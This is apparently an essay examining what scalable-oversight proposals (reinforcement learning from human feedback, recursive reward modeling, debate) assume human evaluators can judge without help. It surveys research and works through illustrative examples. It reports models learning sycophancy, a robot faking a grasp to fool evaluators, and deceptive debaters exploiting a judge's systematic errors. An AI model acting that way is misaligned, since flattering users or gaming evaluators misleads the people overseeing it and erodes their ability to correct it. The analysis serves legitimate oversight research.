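# What published scalable-oversight plans assume human evaluators can do unaided

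## What evaluators are asked to do in scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge directly, usually with help from other AI systems. It is needed because developers have no automatic test for much of what they want from a model, such as sound advice or a fair summary, so they collect human judgments and train the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The evaluator is the person whose judgments are used to train or approve the system. Some authors call this person the "user" or "judge".

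Plans for scalable oversight vary widely in how much AI help they give evaluators, but all of them leave the evaluator something to do alone. An evaluator's unaided competence is what they can judge correctly without an AI system's help. A competence assumption is a claim about what evaluators can do that must be true for a plan to work. These assumptions are easiest to see in ordinary training from human feedback, where the evaluator has no help.

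### Training on a person's preference

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and game-playing programs in a repeating loop. A person watches two clips of the program's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or reports being unable to compare them. A second program, the reward model, learns to score behavior in a way that predicts the person's choices, and the first program trains to raise its score. The evaluator has to recognize the desired behavior but does not need to know how to produce it. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took the evaluator less than an hour.

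Developers train language models in much the same way, with written answers in place of clips. In an invented example, a user writes that he has the flu and asks how many days antibiotics will take to clear it up. In answer A, the model kindly tells him that he should feel better in two or three days. In answer B, which is correct, it tells him that antibiotics will not help because they act on bacteria and flu is a virus. Suppose 100 evaluators compare the two answers, and 95 choose B while five choose A because they misread the question or press the wrong key.

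The reward model turns those choices into scores. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer B to A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

A 95% preference for B corresponds to B scoring about 2.9 higher. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model learns to correct people who think antibiotics cure flu.

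Now suppose that 70 of the hundred prefer A. Perhaps they find it warmer or also believe that antibiotics cure flu. The score difference is now about 0.85 in favor of the false answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can amplify such a preference. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. In an idealized form of this training, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. If A and B were the only possible answers and the model initially gave each half the time, training would raise the probability of A to 70% with β = 1, about 93% with β = 3, and nearly 99% with β = 5.

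Developers now often use software to check answers where it can. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites the model Seed1.5 Thinking, whose developers used automatic verifiers for checkable tasks and, for open-ended ones, a learned reward model that compares pairs of answers. The evaluator's competence matters most for open-ended tasks.

### Random and systematic error

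The five evaluators who pressed the wrong key and the 70 who preferred the false answer all made mistakes, but collecting more data corrects only the first kind. If the slips are random, they average out over many judgments, but systematic errors, which evaluators share and repeat, remain. Asking ten thousand people about the flu answers would give an estimate of the 70% accurate to within about one percentage point, but the reward model would still learn to prefer the false answer.

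According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, averaging reduces evaluators' errors when those errors are independent and centered on a stable preference. Errors that lean in one direction survive averaging even if no evaluator influences any other. Correlation between evaluators also makes averaging less effective, because a thousand correlated judgments carry less information than a thousand independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stress from annotators' working conditions causes a shared lean, and they propose a way to test this, but the point about averaging does not depend on that hypothesis.

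OpenAI's 2017 announcement describes an early case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Hiring more evaluators would not have helped, because everyone looking through that camera would have made the same mistake. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, having more candidates made the picks more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good evidence about reward models but weaker evidence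 of how often human evaluators share a preference for the wrong answer, since a reward model can make errors that people didn't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on features like length, jargon and vagueness, and found that they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined human choices directly, using an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user. In three large datasets, people favored the more agreeable answer only weakly, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across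 five countries for a dataset on diverse values disfavored it by 2.3. The flu case, with its 70%, is therefore possible but should not be taken as typical. Whether evaluators share an error seems to depend on who they are and what the developer asks them to do, so an assumption about evaluators' competence can hold for one group and fail for another.

A low error rate among evaluators is not very reassuring, because training does not sample their mistakes at random. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes sycophancy as a simple habit that earns a good deal of reward, so training tends to favor it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that in research done by AI systems, optimization would leave mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

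### Why AI help leaves a person in place

Evaluators cannot judge some work at all without help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives the examples of machine code, a corporate computer network, the internal activations of a neural network, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear only after a delay. A person could still choose between two versions of any of these, but the choice would provide very little information for training the reward model.

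The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. For example, an AI assistant might summarize a long document for the evaluator, run code, or search code for mistakes.

The assistant that helps the evaluator is also a trained system, so someone must have judged whether its help was good. In Leike and colleagues' scheme, the evaluator also trains the assistant by giving feedback on its help. A second assistant could take over that job, but then someone would have to judge the second assistant's help. Eventually the chain ends with a person who either judges an assistant's help or decides to rely on it without judging it.

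Assistance does not always improve evaluators' judgments. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with evaluators who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. The simple forms of assistance tested gave no overall advantage, although in one study, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from earlier, more hopeful work and concluded that its evaluators had probably done well in part because they knew things the models did not. If so, some of the success attributed to the method came from the evaluators' unaided competence, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare any assisted evaluator with one who accepts the model's answer.

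### Seven tasks a plan may leave to the evaluator

"Human judgment" covers several jobs. Suppose an AI system has written a program that calculates drug doses for a hospital, and a pharmacist must approve it. Under a scalable-oversight plan, she might have to do any of the following.

1. Judge an outcome. She looks at the finished program, or at the doses it produces, and decides whether it is good. This is what the evaluators did in the flu case. She need not know which of the system's choices made the program good or bad.

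2. Check a single step. She reads the one line that converts pounds to kilograms and decides whether it is correct. Debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, tries to bring a large disagreement down to a step of this size. A person may manage it who could never judge the whole program, though a program made of correct lines can still leave out something vital.

3. Adjudicate a criticism. An AI critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's output, reports that the program doubles the dose whenever a patient's weight is missing. The pharmacist has to decide whether the flaw is real and whether it matters. Critics can be persuasive about flaws that do not exist, so this takes some resistance to argument as well as knowledge of the subject.

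4. Split an evaluation into parts. She might assign one assistant to the arithmetic and another to drug interactions. Leike and colleagues warn that the split must be exhaustive, because the system may do anything at all with an aspect that nobody assesses. If she forgets kidney function, no assistant's report on the arithmetic will reveal it. She must also put the reports back together, and the post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing methods have no good way to combine evidence from correlated sources. Five favorable reports from copies of one model may be worth little more than one.

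5. Choose the measure of success. Someone decides whether the program should minimize dosing errors, save time or please the doctors who use it, and how to weigh these against each other.

6. Recognize that a question is beyond her judgment. Christiano and colleagues gave their evaluators a way to do this, the option of reporting that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data. The option protects only against ignorance that the evaluator notices. Someone who sees a robot hand apparently close around an object has no reason to use it.

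7. Decide when to trust an assistant. Leike and colleagues expect evaluators to leave more and more of the details to automated systems once they are confident that these do the work competently. The pharmacist then stops reading the interaction reports and relies on them. Her decision needs evidence about the assistant's record, including on cases where it was wrong and she could find out.

People who are competent at one task may not be competent at another, and a plan can fail at a task that its designers hardly thought of as evaluation, such as choosing what to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. One of the changes was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment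 was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The users may have reported accurately what they liked, but the developers gave those ratings too much weight. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because trial users' responses were positive.

### Finding the assumptions that a plan leaves unsaid

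A competence assumption is stated if it is written in the plan, and justified if the plan also includes an argument or evidence for it. For example, Leike and colleagues state as their "Assumption 2" that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. An assumption is implicit if the plan needs it but does not state it.

Implicit assumptions are hard to find by reading because they are not written down. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a method, first developed for military planners, for finding "load-bearing" assumptions, meaning those that the plan's success depends on heavily. His example is a man who plans a romantic dinner at a seafood restaurant without asking whether his guest eats seafood. We can test an oversight plan in the same way, by supposing that the evaluator cannot do one of the seven tasks and checking whether the plan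 still works. If it does not, the plan assumes that the evaluator can do that task, whether or not this is stated.

In the flu example, evaluators may not be able to tell which of the two answers is true. If they guess, about half choose each answer, the scores come out equal, and training leaves the model unchanged. If they report that they cannot compare the answers, the pair drops out of the data and the model learns nothing from it. If they choose the kinder answer, training moves the model toward the falsehood. The plan fails in all three cases, though only the last makes the model worse. The plan therefore assumes that evaluators can usually tell which answer is better, and that when they cannot, they either notice or make errors that do not consistently favor one kind of answer.

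"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" states the first assumption openly, presenting its method as one for tasks where people can recognize the behavior they want but can't demonstrate it. In its experiments, contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description and typically took three to five seconds per comparison gave feedback good enough to train most of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks. This evidence justifies the assumption for those tasks but not for medical advice. The second assumption is implicit. The paper allows for human error by supposing a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, but its formula has no term for an error that evaluators share. OpenAI's announcement comes closer to stating the problem when it describes the robot hand and warns that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

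The second assumption is also difficult to justify for hard questions. A UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes assuming that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, without anyone knowing which, and designing a method that tolerates that many errors. A commenter asked how to measure that fraction when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply was that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and that the difference between the two sets of answers gives some indication of the error rate. This works only if the larger team does not make the same mistakes.

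## Recursive reward modeling and the claim that judging is easier than doing

Recursive reward modeling is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that people cannot judge alone. People first train a simple system on judgments they can make themselves, then use it to help them judge a more capable system, and repeat the process with increasingly capable systems. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in 2018. They present it as a research direction that may not succeed, and warn against reading it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. Its assumptions are therefore best read as claims that later research has to establish.

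### How each agent helps to train the next

The evaluator first trains an agent, A1, on her own unaided judgments, as the flu evaluators did with their model. A1 then helps her judge the work of a second agent, A2, and her assisted judgments train A2. At step k, agent A(k−1) helps her evaluate A(k). A(k−1) might give her background information, summarize a large amount of data, explain what is going on inside A(k), or solve a smaller problem she gives it.

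The assistant, A1, does a different task from the agent, A2, rather than the same task on a smaller scale. If A2 writes novels, A1 might summarize plots. A1's task has to be simpler and narrower than A2's, because otherwise the evaluator would find A1 just as hard to train. At every level, the evaluator judges both the agent's work and the assistant's help.

### What "easier" means in Assumption 2

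The scheme depends on Assumption 2, which holds that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If this is true, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. It also lets the recursion extend to harder tasks, because helping to evaluate a piece of work should then be easier than producing it.

Leike and colleagues allow "easier" to mean less labor, less effort or fewer insights, or something like the formal measures of difficulty in computer science. A task can be easy by one of these measures and hard by another. Checking a long set of accounts takes hours of labor but hardly any insight, while finding the gap in a proof may take a single insight that more labor won't produce. An assistant that reads quickly would help with the accounts but might not help with the proof.

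Evaluation can also be easier than production and still be too hard for the evaluator. Suppose the hospital's dosing program took a team of specialists a year to write and would take one specialist a month to check. Checking it is much easier than writing it, but a pharmacist with one free afternoon still can't do it. The scheme must therefore also assume that evaluation is easy enough for the person who has to do it. Leike and colleagues never state this as a general assumption, but they hope to make it true by having assistants take over the parts the evaluator cannot manage.

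*The Future of Facts* (2026) gives two explanations for why language models are often better at verifying answers than at producing them. For some problems, checking a solution takes less computation than finding one. For factual questions, verifying is easier in the way that picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. If people are similar, checking a factual answer is easier only for someone who already knows the fact. Evaluators who believe that antibiotics cure flu, for example, would not recognize the correct answer when shown it.

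Leike and colleagues make one exception to Assumption 2, for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Writing "yes" takes no effort, but to judge whether "yes" is right, the evaluator has to answer the question herself. They argue that the assumption holds again if she also asks for an explanation, because judging an explanation is typically easier than producing one. They offer no evidence for this, and she now has to judge an argument. If she rewards explanations that convince her, training will favor convincing explanations whether or not the answer is right. A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation, so checking one does not check the other. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) cites recent findings that reward models which write out their reasoning can choose the better response and still give an unreliable rationale.

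### The novel and the research paper

The proposal's first example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To judge a novel unaided, the evaluator would have to read all of it. Instead, assistants summarize the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Each task covers one aspect of the book and produces far less text than a novel. Leike and colleagues say most educated humans could do these tasks.

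This remark is the most specific claim in the proposal about what people can do unaided, and it is plausible. However, someone training a plot summarizer has to know whether its summaries are accurate, so she must read the novels or rely on another summary, although she might do this for a few hundred training examples instead of every book. She must also decide from the assistants' reports whether the novel is any good, and a book can have clean grammar, a coherent plot, consistent characters and fluent prose and still be dull. The remark about educated humans covers the assisting tasks but not this final judgment.

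In the second example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. Another agent reviews whether the first performed the experiments correctly and whether the paper is clear, interesting, novel and faithful to the results. The justification is that writing an excellent paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, while assessing one is often much easier and is done routinely by a large network of peer reviewers.

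Peer reviewers are experts in the field, though, so this example needs a much rarer kind of evaluator than the novel does. To train the reviewing agent, someone has to recognize a good review, which means knowing what earlier papers found and which mistakes are common in such experiments. Leike and colleagues state the competence assumption in this example but justify it weakly, because peer review shows only that people regularly assess research, and they give no figures for how often reviewers are right. This matters because Leike later relied on the same principle at OpenAI, in a plan to have AI systems do alignment research.

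### What the P-versus-NP analogy supports

Leike and colleagues' main general argument for Assumption 2 comes from the theory of computation. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Their example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Given a proposed trip through 50 towns, anyone can check that each town appears once and that a road joins each stop to the next. Finding such a trip can take exponentially long with known methods. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are much easier to check than to solve.

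A small experiment on this problem supports the idea, because it shows that a system can learn to check something without learning to do it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a language model of about a billion parameters that was trained to tell valid round trips from invalid ones. The model was right on 99.3% of test examples but could not generate a single valid trip.

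But computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the analogy shows that such problems exist, not that writing a novel or a research paper is one of them. Anyone can check a proposed round trip line by line against an exact criterion, and nobody has such a criterion for a good novel. Even in theory, a claim may be quick to check when its opposite is not. A single valid trip proves that one exists, but we know of no equally short proof, in general, that none exists. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they must confirm that a program contains no serious bug.

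Leike and colleagues explain how recursion is meant to help by comparing it to logical statements of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, some condition holds." Agent A2 proposes x, agent A1 responds with a y, and the evaluator checks the condition. In the bug case, x would be the program and y an input that might break it. Adding levels allows more complicated statements, and Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write nearly everything they care about in this form. The analogy comes from the original proposal for debate, which uses it to argue that a judge with limited time could in theory settle problems in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger than NP. However long the statement, the analogy assumes that the evaluator can check the final condition quickly and correctly without help, so it can't be evidence that human evaluators are able to do this.

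It also leaves out what happens when someone trains a system against the checker. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three conditions for a good checker: what it accepts is true, checking takes much less effort than producing the work, and a system trained to win its approval cannot do so with false claims. The paper argues that such checkers exist only in formal domains such as machine-checked proofs, running code and games, and that human raters and reward models fail the third condition when systems are trained hard enough against them. Its evidence is a learned reward model whose scores kept rising while the true quality of the output peaked and then fell, so it supports the claim about human raters less directly. Assumption 2 covers only the second condition, but work that is easy to judge can also be easy to fake, as the robot hand in front of the camera was.

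### Tests of whether judging is easier

Some newer experiments test Assumption 2 on less tidy tasks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended math problems and then checked their own steps, while human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. Each model's verdicts were right more often than its steps were, except on a few problems. A checker that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so the result means that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. This is a real but modest advantage for checking, and the experiment measured it in models rather than people.

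In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging gets easier for people at each further level. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered directly, others judged pairs of answers, and others judged pairs of those judgments. On high-school math, accuracy rose from 66% to 82.5% to 91% across these three levels, and reached 94% when the researchers added one more.

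Participants at higher levels saw more of other people's work, which could explain the improvement. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote among lower-level judgments that took about the same total effort. In math, voting raised the 82.5% to 87%, still four points below the next level. On Chinese reading comprehension, voting did exactly as well as the next level.

The researchers then used harder questions, which AI models answered better than the participants did, and had the models write the answers and critiques. On math with the larger model, people scored 44% unaided, 69% when judging its answers, 70% when judging its critiques, and 66% at the level above that. The model's own answers were right 63% of the time. In three of the four combinations of subject and model, the last level was less accurate than the one before, but only by about 2 to 5 points.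 These results are encouraging for one level of help but give little reason to expect further gains from a third. The experiment also didn't test models trained to mislead the participants.

### A sound first level, a complete split and well-placed trust

Even if Assumption 2 is true, the recursion needs three other things from the evaluator.

The human evaluator's unaided judgments have to be good enough to train A1, because every later agent depends on it. Leike and colleagues say that if errors stay bounded and reward modeling produces aligned agents, we could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned. Induction needs a first case as well as a step from each case to the next, and here the first case is A1. Their Assumption 1 says that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough from feedback, but it largely takes the quality of that feedback for granted. The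 plan therefore assumes a competent evaluator at the first level without saying so, and the remark about educated humans supports that assumption only for the novel.

A poor first level may also be hard to notice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers usually test a reward model the same way they train it, by asking people whether they approve of the resulting behavior, so failures in training and testing tend to coincide. For example, an evaluator who misses sarcasm will train a summarizer that also misses it, and will then find nothing wrong with its summaries.

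The evaluator also has to split the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out. Leike and colleagues state and justify this requirement, and they suggest meeting it by having A2 propose a split and A1 point out what the proposal omits.

Suppose A2 proposes to judge novels on plot, grammar, character and prose, and A1 objects that nobody is checking whether the story copies a published one. The evaluator may never have thought of plagiarism, but she can see at once that it matters. The remedy works well for omissions like this, because recognizing an omission that someone has named is easier than thinking of it. It does nothing about omissions that A1 doesn't name. A1 is the weaker of the two agents and learned from the same evaluator, so it may well overlook what she overlooks. A critic rewarded for naming omissions can also always name another one, so she has to decide which of them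 matter. Judging these objections is easier than listing every criterion herself, but she still has to decide when the list is complete.

Leike and colleagues also suggest basing the feedback on real-world outcomes. That could work for a dosing program if the hospital monitors its patients and can trace harm back to the program. It would help little with the new gene in an ecosystem, because the gene's effects would come too late to guide the feedback.

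Researchers now build models that do some of this splitting. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model that finds the differences between two answers, derives criteria from them, judges the answers on each criterion and then gives a verdict. The model's training includes a separate reward for finding the right differences, so the developers still needed some standard for which differences matter.

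With each added level, the user does a smaller share of the work and each of her judgments has more influence. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them. The user teaches the employees their jobs, teaches the managers how to evaluate, and gives the CEO instructions. The company can then solve problems that nobody could evaluate alone, if every employee is very competent. Leike and colleagues say this depends on trust and discuss ways to gather evidence about an agent, such as testing it on new cases or examining its internal workings. They implicitly assume that users will draw the right conclusions from this evidence and trust only the agents that deserve it.

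### Whether errors accumulate

Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether an assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train. A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Let e(k) be the share of wrong judgments that go into training agent A(k), and suppose that

e(k) = a·e(k−1) + b, with e(0) = 0.

Here b is the share of mistakes the evaluator would make even with perfect help, and a measures how strongly the assistant's errors carry over into her judgments. The values below are illustrative and use a b of 2%.

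| Level | Error with a = 0.5 | Error with a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 14.9% |

When a is below 1, the error approaches but never exceeds b/(1 − a) as levels are added. For a = 0.5, that limit is 4%. When a is above 1, the error grows faster at every level, and by level ten more than half the judgments would be wrong.

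If a = 0.5, half of the assistant's errors never affect the evaluator's judgment, perhaps because she notices that a report contradicts something she knows. If a = 1, every error affects it. A value above 1 means that one bad report spoils several judgments, which could happen if many of them rely on the same summary, or if the new agent learns to exploit whatever its assistants miss. Keeping a low therefore depends on her unaided ability to catch mistakes in help that she asked for because she could not do the work herself.

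The error rate at the first level matters much more when the evaluator catches few errors. If 10% of her unaided judgments were wrong instead of 2%, the error at level five would be 4.4% with a = 0.5, but 31% with a = 1.2. In practice, a probably rises with each level as the work moves further from what she knows. It also differs between kinds of error. She may catch most of an assistant's random errors but none of the mistakes she shares with it, so a low average value of a can hide systematic errors that pass through every level.

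Leike and colleagues hope to dampen errors by using several agents together or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. Both would lower *a*, as long as the agents don't all make the same mistakes.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it, so they must have rejected some of its errors. If they did so because they knew things the model did not, as Recchia and colleagues concluded about some earlier experiments, a will rise as models come to know more than their evaluators.

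Wen and colleagues also had two small open models judge answers in place of people. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models reached the right one between 42% and 56% of the time. Given two wrong answers, one model found the right answer 14% of the time and the other 1%. After two more rounds of critique, both rates were below 3%. Today's leading models are much more capable, but the test shows how a chain of critiques can preserve an error that both starting answers share.

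*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies a similar chain in theory, in which trusted models oversee stronger ones that then become the trusted models for the next step. The estimates come from four games played between AI systems and assume a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player in chess would score about ten points out of eleven. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, and about 10% in both a game about hidden flaws in code and one about persuasion in a war scenario. The rates fell further against stronger systems. No people took part, so the results do not measure human evaluators' ability, but they suggest that adding levels does not by itself make up for a large gap in ability.

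### Summarizing books

A team at OpenAI that Leike helped manage ran an early practical test. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books, most of them novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. At each level, paid labelers wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two model-written ones. The researchers regard this as a form of recursive reward modeling, in which the lower-level summaries help labelers judge the higher-level ones.

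Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a full book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the divided version. Feedback on the early parts of books also carried over to the rest, since a model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as one trained at every level.

To test the model's summaries, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training, and had two labelers read each one. The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 and over 15% a 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's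 memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to mistakes building up from one level to the next. The design made that likely, because labelers judged each higher summary only against the summaries below it. If a lower summary attributed a murder to the wrong character, the labeler would mark a higher summary that repeated the error as accurate. In terms of the formula, she could lower *a* only by noticing that the summaries contradicted each other or made no sense. Labelers also agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues think that letting labelers consult the original text might have helped, but the models of the time could not take in enough text to do the same.

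Splitting the task this way caused further mistakes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues add that a growing love or resentment may show only in details too minor for each chapter's summary, so the final summary misses a major theme. The model summarized every passage, but the split left out the connections between them. Because a program split the text, the experiment did not test whether a person or a model could devise a better split.

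The experiment supports recursive reward modeling for work that takes a long time to judge. Anyone who spent 12 hours reading a book could tell whether its summary was good, and the researchers discovered this way that errors had built up. Extra reading time would not provide such a check if judging the work required knowledge that no evaluator has.

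## Debate and the judge who checks one disputed step

Checking a long report takes an evaluator days, but she can often settle a dispute about one sentence of it in a minute. Debate tries to use this difference by having two AI systems argue about an answer until they disagree about something small enough for a person to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the same year that Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling. AI systems help the evaluator in both schemes, but in debate the two helpers are opponents, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

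### The game and its central claim

Two debaters, usually named Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The human evaluator, called the judge, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and may be instructed to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training makes both debaters better at winning. After training, developers can ask for an answer without running a debate.

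Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They stop when one of them has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind. The judge follows this single line of argument instead of a full comparison of the two places. This assumes that each debater has picked the best objection available, so that if it fails, the others would have failed too.

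The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, because an opponent can beat any liar. Neither debater has to lie, since both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter. It depends on the judge as well as the debaters, because a refutation wins only if she recognizes it as one. In the flu example, Bob can point out that antibiotics don't act on viruses, but a judge who is sure that they do may still side with Alice.

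### Counting primes with a judge who can only add

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theoretical case for debate with an example in which debaters count prime numbers. Suppose they are asked how many primes there are up to 100. The answer is 25, but one debater, Alice, says 26.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The judge checks that 15 and 11 make 26. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, which contains only ten. Alice then splits that range and claims six primes from 51 to 75 and five from 76 to 100. Bob points to the second group. After seven splits, Alice is claiming that 81 is prime. The judge sees that 81 is 9 times 9, so Bob wins.

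The judge has only added, subtracted and checked one number. For primes up to a trillion, too many numbers for anyone to check by hand, the debate would need about 40 splits instead of seven. If Alice had given the right total, she could have answered truthfully at every split, and Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. For each of these problems, there is a judge who needs only polynomial time and reaches the right answer when both debaters play perfectly. Without a debate, a judge who inspects a proposed solution can settle only problems in NP.

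The later paper *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little such a judge has to read when the debate is about a calculation made of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads which operation Bob chose, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with about a million operations, she reads 23 bits.

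### What the theorem assumes about the judge

The theorem assumes a judging procedure chosen to suit the problem, not the abilities of a particular judge, and assumes that the judge applies it without error. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats judges as limited but error-free and gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and they call the complexity results only analogies.

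In the prime example, the judge must know what a prime is and add correctly. Most adults can do both, but we know this from experience with people, not from the theorem. If the judge believed that 81 was prime, Alice would win with a false total, and the proof would still hold, because it applies only to a judge who doesn't make that mistake. The theorem shows how far debate can extend a competent judge's abilities, but it gives no evidence that people can competently judge the steps that would decide real debates.

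### An experiment with a classifier as judge

Irving and colleagues tried the debate game on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from a few of its bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random, and 48.2% of the time when it saw four.

In the debate, two programs saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit, and the other committed in advance to a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge then decided which claim fitted better. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was demanding because the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine possible false digits would have succeeded. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

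The experiment shows that opponents can choose evidence that makes a weak judge much more accurate. But the judge was a classifier trained on correctly labeled images, and the players could not lie about a pixel, so it never had to decide whether a statement was true. The liar also repeatedly exploited a systematic error in the judge. When shown random pixels, the judge confused many different digits, but in debates most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

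They also built a website where two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and a third person judged. In informal play they found lying extremely difficult, but left formal tests to later research.

### What a human judge has to do

In a debate about real work, the last disputed step may contain words the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to four statements from category theory, a branch of mathematics. The statements are roughly that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is therefore unique. Both debaters accept the first three, but Alice rejects the fourth. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that Alice is wrong, because the fourth statement follows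 from the first three whatever the terms mean.

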